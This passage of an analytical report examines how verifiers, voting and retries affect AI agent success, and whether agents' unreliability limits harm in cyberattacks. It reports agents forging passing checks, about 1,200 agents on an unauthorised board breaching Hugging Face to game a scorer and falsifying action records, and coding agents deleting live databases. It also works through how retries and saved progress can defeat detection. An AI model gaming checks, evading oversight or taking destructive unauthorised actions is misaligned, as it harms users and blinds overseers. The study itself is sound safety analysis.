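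This agreement rate measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often they are wrong together, so it is not the r in the formula for effective voters. It still matters for voting, because wrong votes are easier to outvote when they are split among different answers. If three of five models are wrong, the two correct votes win if the three wrong answers all differ, but lose if they are the same.

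Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. In its simplest form, the measure is

(actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

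Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they agree 90% of the time, their similarity score is 0.46. Scores rose as models became more capable, so stronger models resembled one another more than their accuracy alone would explain.

Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, and a hard question may have one tempting wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case good models give the same correct answer and are all marked wrong. Neither study tested models from 2026 or agents that take many actions, so the programming experiment is closer to agents' work.

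Agents can also be unanimously wrong. In DMAIC-Bench's electronics project, they would have voted 13 to 0 for the wrong response to the failed check.

### Which tasks split into checkable steps?

MAKER's puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. Each position has only one correct next move, so correct votes match exactly. A short list describes the whole position, so a fresh copy needs no other history. The copies can also settle on a move before it is made.

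Some ordinary work comes close to this, such as copying figures from forms or converting records by a fixed rule, but repairing software usually doesn't. Two correct repairs may look completely different, so voting requires a way to decide which answers count as the same. Nobody knows in advance which files a fresh copy will need to see. An agent may also have to run the program to find out what is wrong, because copies can't learn how it behaves by voting.

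Another approach is to check each step and retry it if it fails. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the agent and the check stay the same, retrying makes it more likely that some result will pass but doesn't make the accepted results more accurate. Suppose an agent gets a step right 80% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. About 1.4% of accepted results will be wrong, however many retries the agent gets. Even if every step of a 100-step task eventually passes, all 100 will be right only about 25% of the time.

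Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound for this procedure. If at most a share α of accepted results is wrong, the check rejects at most a share ρ of attempts, and each of N steps allows R attempts, the chance that every step ends with a correct result is at least

((1 − ρ^R)(1 − α))^N

As the number of attempts R grows, (1 − ρ^R) approaches 1, but α doesn't change. For this bound to guarantee 95% success, α has to be below about one in 2,000 for a hundred steps and one in 20 million for a million steps. An agent that can repair errors later may manage with a weaker check. The bound is a mathematical result, and the paper's experiments don't test it directly.

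Both methods need someone to split the task first. Meyerson and colleagues began to automate this with a version of MAKER in which some agents propose ways to divide a problem in two and others vote on the proposals. They tested it on multiplication, again with GPT-4.1 mini. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but schoolchildren learn to split a multiplication into smaller ones, and the method surely appears many times in the model's training text. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no workable split, or none that anyone can find at a reasonable cost.

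Voting on a plan helps only if the agent usually chooses a good one. The two agents described earlier always fail after a bad early choice. The first chooses badly one time in ten, and voting on that choice until one option leads by two votes raises its success rate from 72% to 79%. The second chooses badly nine times in ten, and the same voting lowers its success rate from 8% to 1%. If most copies of the file-conversion agent assume that dates put the day first, they will settle on that rule and then vote almost unanimously for the wrong date in every record.

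## When checking and retrying whole runs helps

Many tasks can't be split into steps that copies of an agent can vote on, but an operator can still run the whole task several times and keep one result. This helps only if there is a way to tell which result to keep. If an agent succeeds on 30% of its runs, an operator who picks one of ten runs at random will succeed 30% of the time.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) splits the chance of success into two factors: the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and the chance that the verifier then picks a correct one. More attempts raise only the first. For example, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers competition mathematics problems correctly 27% of the time. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, it finds the right answer at least once on 98% of the problems, but its most common answer is right on only about 43%.

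### Three ways to try again

After a failed run, an operator can restart from scratch, restart with notes from that run, or resume from a saved point in it.

| Type of retry | What carries over | Errors it can remove | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh restart | Nothing | Random slips, including an unlucky choice of plan | Errors the agent makes on nearly every run |
| Restart with notes | An account of what went wrong | Random slips, and repeated errors that the notes identify | Errors the notes miss or misdiagnose |
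| Resume from a saved point | All work up to that point | Random slips after that point | Mistakes made before it, and repeated errors |

If the file-conversion agent opens only one example on nearly every run, restarting it from scratch will seldom help, but giving it a note that another example contradicts its date rule could. Someone first has to work out what went wrong, though, and a wrong diagnosis can mislead the agent on the new run. The evidence on notes is mixed. Plans drawn from earlier runs improved GPT-5's results in the computer-use tests but slightly worsened Claude's, and Cheng and colleagues found that models shown a failed attempt tend to make similar errors.

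Resuming from a saved state can save a lot of work. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each. If only a check at the end can detect a slip, the agent needs about 273 steps on average for each success. If the scaffold saves the state every ten steps and a perfect check catches any slip before the next save, the agent needs about 111 steps. But this requires a reliable check at every save, and the scaffold has to restore the environment as well as the agent's memory.

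The saved point must also come before the mistake. In the failed software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the median first mistake came at step 14 and the median run had 23 steps, so resuming just before the mistake would typically keep more than half of the work. The first mistake tends to come much earlier in terminal runs, so resuming just before it would keep only about a quarter of the work.

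### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose a run succeeds with probability p, and the verifier accepts good runs at rate t and bad runs at rate f. A run is both good and accepted with probability pt, and both bad and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. An accepted run is therefore good with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 10% of runs are good (p = 0.1), and the verifier accepts 95% of good runs (t = 0.95) and 5% of bad ones (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 runs, it accepts 95 of the 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones. So 95 of the 140 accepted runs are good, or 68%. As with checks on single steps, retrying can't raise this figure.

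The table shows how the results change with more attempts if the operator stops at the first accepted run.

| Attempts allowed | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with this verifier | Ends with a bad run accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% | 31% |
| No limit | 100% | 68% | 32% |

If the verifier accepted every good run, the ceiling would rise only from 68% to 69%. But cutting f, the share of bad runs it accepts, from 5% to 0.5% would raise the ceiling to 95%. The ceiling also falls as the task gets harder. With the original verifier, it is 16% for an agent that succeeds once in a hundred runs.

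If p is zero, the ceiling is also zero, because every accepted run is a bad one. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that the verifier has accepted one. Retrying can therefore hide a systematic deficit without fixing it. Agents A and B both succeed on half of their runs. With this verifier and unlimited retries, A reaches 95%, but B stays at 50% because the operator always ends up accepting a bad run on the tasks B can't do.

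### Why later successes deserve less trust

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then checked the accepted programs with a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. In many cases, even with unlimited retries, a weaker model could not match what GPT-4o achieved in one attempt.

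They then counted each correct program as a gain and each accepted wrong one as a penalty. Even when extra attempts carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero when the penalty for errors was high. Easy problems pass early, so those still being retried mostly have a low p and a low ceiling. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong.

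Iyengar also measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests. On the same benchmark, it rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' results, because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. If Vicuna succeeded 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, and the tests accepted every correct program, their ceilings would be 88% and 95%. Because f varies between models, an operator has to measure it again after switching models.

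A verifier can do harm when an agent makes only one attempt, because there is no other run to use if it rejects a correct one. In Iyengar's analysis of a software repair agent, discarding runs that a language model judged doubtful lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The model had rejected nearly a quarter of the correct repairs.

### Scout

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small verifier with 4 billion parameters, on their labelled terminal and software runs. Scout reads a run step by step and marks each step as correct or incorrect. It first learned from explanations that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with access to the human labels. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching those labels. Because most steps are correct, a verifier could look accurate by approving everything. The reward on failed runs therefore multiplied the share of correct steps Scout recognised by the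 share of wrong steps it caught, so approving every step earned nothing.

To choose among several runs at the same task, the researchers kept the one that Scout thought most likely to be correct.

| Benchmark | Runs to choose from | Success on one run | Success with Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

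On the same Terminal-Bench runs, the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% as the verifier. Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.9%, slightly worse than picking at random.

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the 8.4-point gain amounts to seven or eight tasks. Scout was also trained on runs from the same families of benchmarks, so it may have learned something about particular tasks. BixBench is a fairer test of whether Scout's skill transfers, because its training included no science runs. Scout gained only 3.1 points there from 16 candidates.

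Scout's gain on SWE-bench is smaller than it looks because the 75.6% baseline is the score of Claude Opus 4.6 alone, while Scout chose among runs from three models. The candidate runs came from Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), who used five runs of Opus 4.6 for each terminal task but a mixture of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for the software tasks. Opus 4.5 alone scores 76.8%, only 1.2 points below Scout.

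A perfect selector would pick a successful run whenever one exists. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports this upper limit for similar sets of runs. With five GPT-5.5 runs per terminal task, a single run succeeded 83.1% of the time, the team's verifier's choice 86.5% and a perfect selector's choice 92.1%. On SWE-bench, the figures were 76.1%, 78.2% and 84.4%. If the limits for Scout's runs were about the same, Scout closed roughly four fifths of the gap between a single run and perfect selection on Terminal-Bench, but only about a quarter on SWE-bench.

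### Why judges rarely find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues also asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run. The models named the exact step in 7% to 27% of software runs and 23% to 32% of terminal runs.

Some judges often failed to detect that a run contained a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the software runs that contained one, and it found the exact step in 7%. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% but found the exact step in just 22%, though it came within three steps in 49%. A scaffold that resumes from before a suspected mistake should therefore start several steps earlier than the judge's estimate.

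Rahman and colleagues blame the length of the runs. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63% of the faulty science runs, which averaged only 12 steps. This comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because even a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer steps, and it includes only 38 faulty science runs. The task is also hard in itself, since human annotators sometimes disagreed.

Deciding whether a run contains any mistake is easier, but the judges often missed mistakes and often flagged runs that had none. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts. The last two columns apply the ceiling formula, counting a run as good if it has no labelled mistake.

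| Judge and type of run | Accepts good runs (t) | Accepts bad runs (f) | Ceiling if p = 0.1 | Ceiling if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 45% | 18% | 22% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 83% | 68% | 12% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 20% | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 49% | 8% | 41% | 86% |

Retrying a software task would achieve almost nothing with Opus 4.6 as the judge, because Opus 4.6 accepts bad runs nearly as often as good ones. The figures for terminal runs may understate the judges' accuracy, because many of these runs fail without a labelled mistake, and a judge that flags one may be right about the outcome.

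### Checkers that share the agent's blind spots

The ceiling formula uses a single value of f, but a checker may catch some kinds of error and miss others. Suppose the file-conversion agent assumes on most runs that dates put the day first, and a second copy of the same model reviews the program. The reviewer may catch nearly all typing errors but make the same assumption about dates. In that case f is close to 1 on this task, so an accepted program is hardly more likely to be right than any other.

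Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six models. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling falls when acceptance of wrong answers grows by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones, as it did here. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. There, taking the majority of nine judgements cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

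Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar limit, because averaging can't remove the errors the judge makes every time. When Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare a successful run with a failed one, averaging 16 evaluations raised its accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%.

The result of a test that runs in the environment doesn't depend on how convincing a model's reasoning is. If a file contains the date 03/25/2026, a program that reads the day first will crash or produce an impossible month. Visible failures like these make a large difference to agents. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

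The test still has to check the right thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In a successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In a failed run, it created a new database and never compared the results on the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging both runs, noticed the difference but treated it as minor. When limited to whole-number scores from 1 to 5, it gave both runs the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations. Tests that an agent writes for itself can repeat its misunderstanding, and Rahman and colleagues saw some agents forge a passing check.

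### Which gains are evidence of random slips

A gain from retrying is good evidence of random slips if the same agent repeats the same task under the same conditions, and an independent check confirms that some runs succeed and others fail. Scout's Terminal-Bench result meets this standard. A selector can pick a successful run only if there is one, so Opus 4.6 must have solved at least 90% of the tasks in one or more of its five runs. It failed 18.2% of all runs, and tasks it never solved account for at most 9.8 percentage points of that. Therefore, at least 46% of its failed runs were on tasks it solved in another run.

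Using Scout instead of Gemini 3 Flash as the verifier raised success from 80.9% to 90.2%, but both chose from the same finished runs, so the difference comes entirely from better checking. The SWE-bench gain is also weak evidence of random slips, because its candidates came from three models, which may each fail consistently on different tasks.

When an agent does better after restarting with notes, the notes may have supplied knowledge it lacks on every run, or it may just have been lucky on another try. An experimenter can tell these apart by comparing restarts with notes against the same number of fresh restarts. A rise in accepted runs is not evidence of more successes until a better check confirms those runs, because an agent that never succeeds will also get more runs accepted by mistake if it keeps trying.

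If retrying doesn't help, the agent may be failing every time, or the verifier may be unable to recognise its successes. An evaluator who saw only Llama's majority answers would have concluded that it could solve fewer than half of the mathematics problems, although it had answered nearly all of them correctly at least once.

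## Whether unreliability limits harm when attempts can be repeated

According to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, autonomous cyberattacks remained limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* lists the failures behind this judgement: agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state and could not recover from simple errors without help.

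The experts took a similar view of AI systems escaping human control. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments.

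Neither body concluded that unreliable agents are safe. The experts wrote that AI systems could already help human attackers with many of the separate steps of an attack, and that autonomous agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

Written out, the safety-margin argument has three premises:

1. The most serious harms take a long chain of work.
2. An agent working alone fails most chains of that length.
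3. Nobody can make up for those failures by trying again.

The experts' general findings support the second premise. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that models are less reliable on projects with many steps. The third premise is the weakest and often goes unstated. We assume for now that no person helps the agent and that a failed attempt doesn't use up the opportunity.

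Retrying also requires some way to recognise success. Someone breaking into a computer network can usually tell whether they have gained control of it. This is harder for someone developing a weapon, because tests may be slow, expensive or conspicuous.

### Attempts that nobody notices

An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. An agent that fails 95% of the time therefore has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 95% chance in 59. A high failure rate caused by random slips thus gives little protection if attempts take little time or money and nobody notices them.

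Now suppose that a defender notices each failed attempt with probability d and puts a stop to all further ones. The defender could be the target's security team or the company that runs the model. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, fails and ends the campaign with probability d(1 − q), or fails unnoticed. An unnoticed failure only leads to another try, so the chance of success before being stopped is

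q / (q + d(1 − q))

| Chance of success per attempt (q) | d = 2% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 72% | 34% | 10% |
| 30% | 96% | 81% | 46% |

Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failure is noticed. When both are small, the attacker will probably succeed if q is larger than d and will probably be stopped if q is smaller. An agent's success rate is therefore of little use for judging the margin of safety without an estimate of how often its failures are noticed.

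The formula may underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who loses one account can open another. It may also overestimate that chance, because a defender who notices one attempt may fix the weakness behind it, and a long attempt gives the defender more chances to detect it than a short one.

Retrying against the same target does not help an agent whose failures are systematic. Suppose an erratic agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any network on each attempt, while a limited agent always breaks into one network in twenty and never into the others. With d at 2%, the erratic agent has a 72% chance of breaking into a particular network before it is stopped, but the limited agent's chance stays at 5% however often it tries.

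However, an attacker who will accept any network can use the limited agent against 14 different ones and have a better than even chance of getting into at least one. A systematic deficit can therefore protect a particular target very well and still leave a large population of targets exposed.

### Keeping the finished stages

Many long tasks can be completed over several attempts. Suppose a task has ten stages and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. It completes all ten in a row about once in a thousand runs (0.5¹⁰). On average, it needs 2,046 stage attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 20 if it can save its progress and repeat just the stage that failed.

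Saved progress also makes detection less effective, because there are far fewer failures to detect. If each attempt at a stage has a 50% chance of success, and each failure has probability d of being detected and ending the run, the agent completes a stage with probability 1/(1 + d) and all ten stages with probability 1/(1 + d)^10.

| Chance that a failure is noticed (d) | Success when every failure means starting again | Success when finished stages are kept |
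|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 1% | 39% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% |

A success rate for whole runs can greatly understate what an agent could do for someone who saves its work between attempts. How far this applies depends on the task. For example, an attacker may keep access to a system for weeks, or lose it as soon as the owner resets a password.

If the agent can never do one of the ten stages, it can't get past that stage, even if it saves its progress. This protection is complete, but it depends on a single gap. Once a new model, a better scaffold or a plan from elsewhere gives the agent a 50% chance at the missing stage, it again needs only about 20 stage attempts. The protection can therefore disappear in a day, whereas protection from random slips shrinks gradually as agents improve.

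### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the agent tries to take over. *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) notes that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Cooling Tower*, a separate range, focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The more secure *Zero Energy* followed in December.

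| Published (2026) | Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
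| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May figures come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Axios gives GPT-5.5's first reported result as 2 of 10.

If Mythos Preview's true chance of success per attempt in April was 30%, five attempts would have given it an 83% chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to estimate the true chance precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%. The rise from 3 to 6 completed runs could also be luck.

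The failed runs on *The Last Ones* were far from harmless. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across ten runs, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same risk of ending the run, they would have averaged only about 12. The failures may have clustered at harder steps late in the chain. Some runs may also have used up their 100-million-token budget, since AISI found that performance was still improving at that limit.

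Another result in the May post shows how a token limit can make a model seem to lack an ability. AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its separate set of shorter cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks every time within this limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

The *Cooling Tower* results are the clearest public example of a barrier that fell quickly. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range and never finished. A month later, before the developer had released a new model, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), and it finished three of ten runs. Anyone relying on the April result would have had to reconsider by then.

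*Zero Energy* has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts and adds that an infrastructure fault cut short another GPT-6 Astra run.

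GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on this range, so its true success rate there is very probably above 78%, and unreliability provides little margin of safety. Attempts are also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This result may not apply directly to real companies, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The simulated network was also small and lacked the cloud services on which most organisations run much of their computing. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve the models' results.

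None of these tests measured d, the chance that a defender notices a failed attempt. The two earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. *Zero Energy* had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

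For attacks of this kind, then, most of the remaining protection must come from detection, model safeguards and limits on who can use the models. Safeguards and access limits don't apply in the same way to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that this doesn't show how soon they will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

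### Agents that shared their results

The formula for m tries treats each attempt as separate, but agents may be able to learn from one another's failures. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber tasks, and meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them came to share an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 took part in an attack that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

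Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, so they could not have succeeded honestly however many times they retried. They looked instead for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents reached several milestones by pooling their results. A single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached them, even in a very long run. Some agents ruined their chances at their own task to run an experiment for the others. Their runs failed, but the results stayed on the board for other agents to use, so the progress outlasted the runs that produced it.

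It is unclear how much the sharing helped. Wijk and colleagues didn't test how difficult the milestones were, and they note that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. They had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

The agents also shared a false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the benchmark asked for, but because of this belief they didn't use them. They spent days trying to get around the imagined check, and by July 13 they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. More agents and more messages didn't correct the error, much as extra votes don't correct a mistake that every copy makes.

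The agents never achieved their goal, but they still did harm by breaking into Hugging Face as a step toward it. This doesn't fit the safety-margin argument, which usually treats harm as the end of a long chain of steps that the agent has to complete.

The incident also suggests that detection isn't guaranteed. The message board operated for days, and OpenAI says agents had used similar boards in training since May. Many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended around the start of July 12, but the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases they found were small tests, but a monitor that relies on such records may overestimate d.

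The 700 agents' decisions were not independent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. If one copy of a model is willing to join such an effort, most other copies probably are too.

### Evaluations that bear on the margin

To show that unreliability limits harm, an evaluator has to report the number of attempts on each target as well as the average success rate. If an agent fails all ten of its test runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%, and an agent with that rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate per run is below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 runs with no successes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, those runs would cost about $50,000, though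 failed runs may cost more than successful ones.

The report should also give each attempt's budget in tokens, time and money, and show whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out. It should show whether the agent could save its work, resume from a finished stage or pass results to other runs. If it couldn't, the evaluator can start some runs from the later stages and measure the success rate at each of them.

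What an evaluator should measure depends on why runs fail. If runs fail at different places, the evaluator should estimate how often a determined user would succeed by repeating stages. If they all stop at the same place, it is more useful to supply the missing step and see how far the agent then gets. If the agent goes on to finish the task, its inability to do that one step was all that prevented it from succeeding.

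Evaluators need to measure detection separately, using defenders who can respond, and estimate how many failed attempts those defenders notice and how quickly. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Until such results exist, evaluators can report how low d, the share of failed attempts that defenders notice, would have to be for the agent to have an even chance of succeeding before it is detected. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts is more likely than not to do so if defenders notice fewer than about one in 19 failures.

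## Irreversible actions and human correction

The calculations for repeated attacks assumed that the agent can try again after a failure and that nobody helps it. Both assumptions are often wrong, because some steps allow only one try and most agents work for somebody who can step in.

### Steps that allow only one try

Suppose a harmful plan ends with a 50-step stage that the agent can attempt only once, because a failure would alert the target or use up scarce supplies. If each step has a 2% chance of a fatal slip, the agent has a 36% chance of completing the stage (0.98⁵⁰). If it could retry freely, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within five attempts. Random slips therefore do make this plan less likely to succeed, because the agent can't retry after one.

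Random slips hold the agent back less if the attacker can correct them before the agent acts. An irreversible action can't be undone and retried, but it can still be checked or voted on beforehand. For example, three copies of the agent could propose each step, and the scaffold could carry out the majority's choice. If the copies slip independently, the majority is wrong on at most 0.12% of steps, and the chance of completing the stage rises to 94%.

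Rehearsal helps an attacker whose agent has systematic deficits. Agents A and B each have a 50% chance of success in a single try at a randomly chosen task, but A fails at random while B always fails at the same tasks. An attacker who can rehearse on a faithful copy of each task will learn which ones B can do, and can then choose one of those. Rehearsing with A doesn't help, because A still has a 50% chance on its next attempt at any task. So when an attacker gets only one real attempt but can practice many times beforehand, random slips may protect people better than systematic deficits do.

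A slip may harm an ordinary user even if a later retry succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its runs, and one run in a thousand destroys data that the user can't replace. Retrying each task until it succeeds takes two runs on average, which doubles the risk per task to 0.2%. After 500 tasks, the user has a 63% chance of having lost data. Halving the rate of destructive runs would lower that chance to 39%, while a backup that works 99 times out of 100 would lower it to 1%.

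### Damage in runs that pass

Rahman and colleagues searched the runs in their TRAVERSE study for harmful actions, including the runs that solved the task. A keyword search found candidates, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified each one after reading the whole run. It flagged 65 actions as unsafe, including 19 file overwrites, 17 data deletions and 13 database destructions. It classified 75% of them as irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. It also labeled all 65 unnecessary for the task, but it probably would not have flagged a deletion that the task required.

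In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. In another solved run, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session. Many such actions came late in long runs, when the agent was trying to free resources and keep going.

A second language model judged the same runs, and the two judges differed more on this measure than on any other. One found an irreversible destructive action in 3 solved runs, and the other found one in 14. The study's counts imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%. This range is too uncertain to estimate the rate for agents in general, but it shows that runs counted as solved can still include permanent damage.

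Human annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps. They marked a step as wrong only if it led away from solving the task, which deleting someone else's files may not do. Scout, the small verifier, learned from the same labels, so using it to choose among runs may do little to prevent such damage. According to the paper, a simple pattern search for dangerous commands would miss 77% of the unsafe actions. This seems inconsistent with the keyword search that supplied the candidates, unless that search was much broader.

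The audit didn't compare repeated runs of the same task, so it can't show whether an agent would do the same damage again.

### Deleted databases

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that it deleted the database with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

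Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Users who delete a database on Railway's website have 48 hours to cancel, but the agent used the API, which deleted it immediately. The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway later recovered the data.

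According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not understood how Railway's storage worked across test and live systems. An agent's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of the cause, even though this one sounds like a gap in its world model. A single accident can't show whether the agent made a rare bad choice or would usually choose deletion in that situation, though PocketOS would have suffered the same outage in either case.

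Another accident shows the limits of written instructions. In July 2025, an agent from Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which cites posts by the agent's user, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system, but the agent still had permission to make them.

Backups help little if the agent can delete them too. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who gave an agent 11 repair jobs. Ten went smoothly, but in the last, the agent followed folder links out of a test copy and deleted about 48,000 live files, along with the stored history that could have restored them. This account relies on one developer's post, which has since been deleted, so it is less certain than the other two.

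### People who fill an agent's gaps

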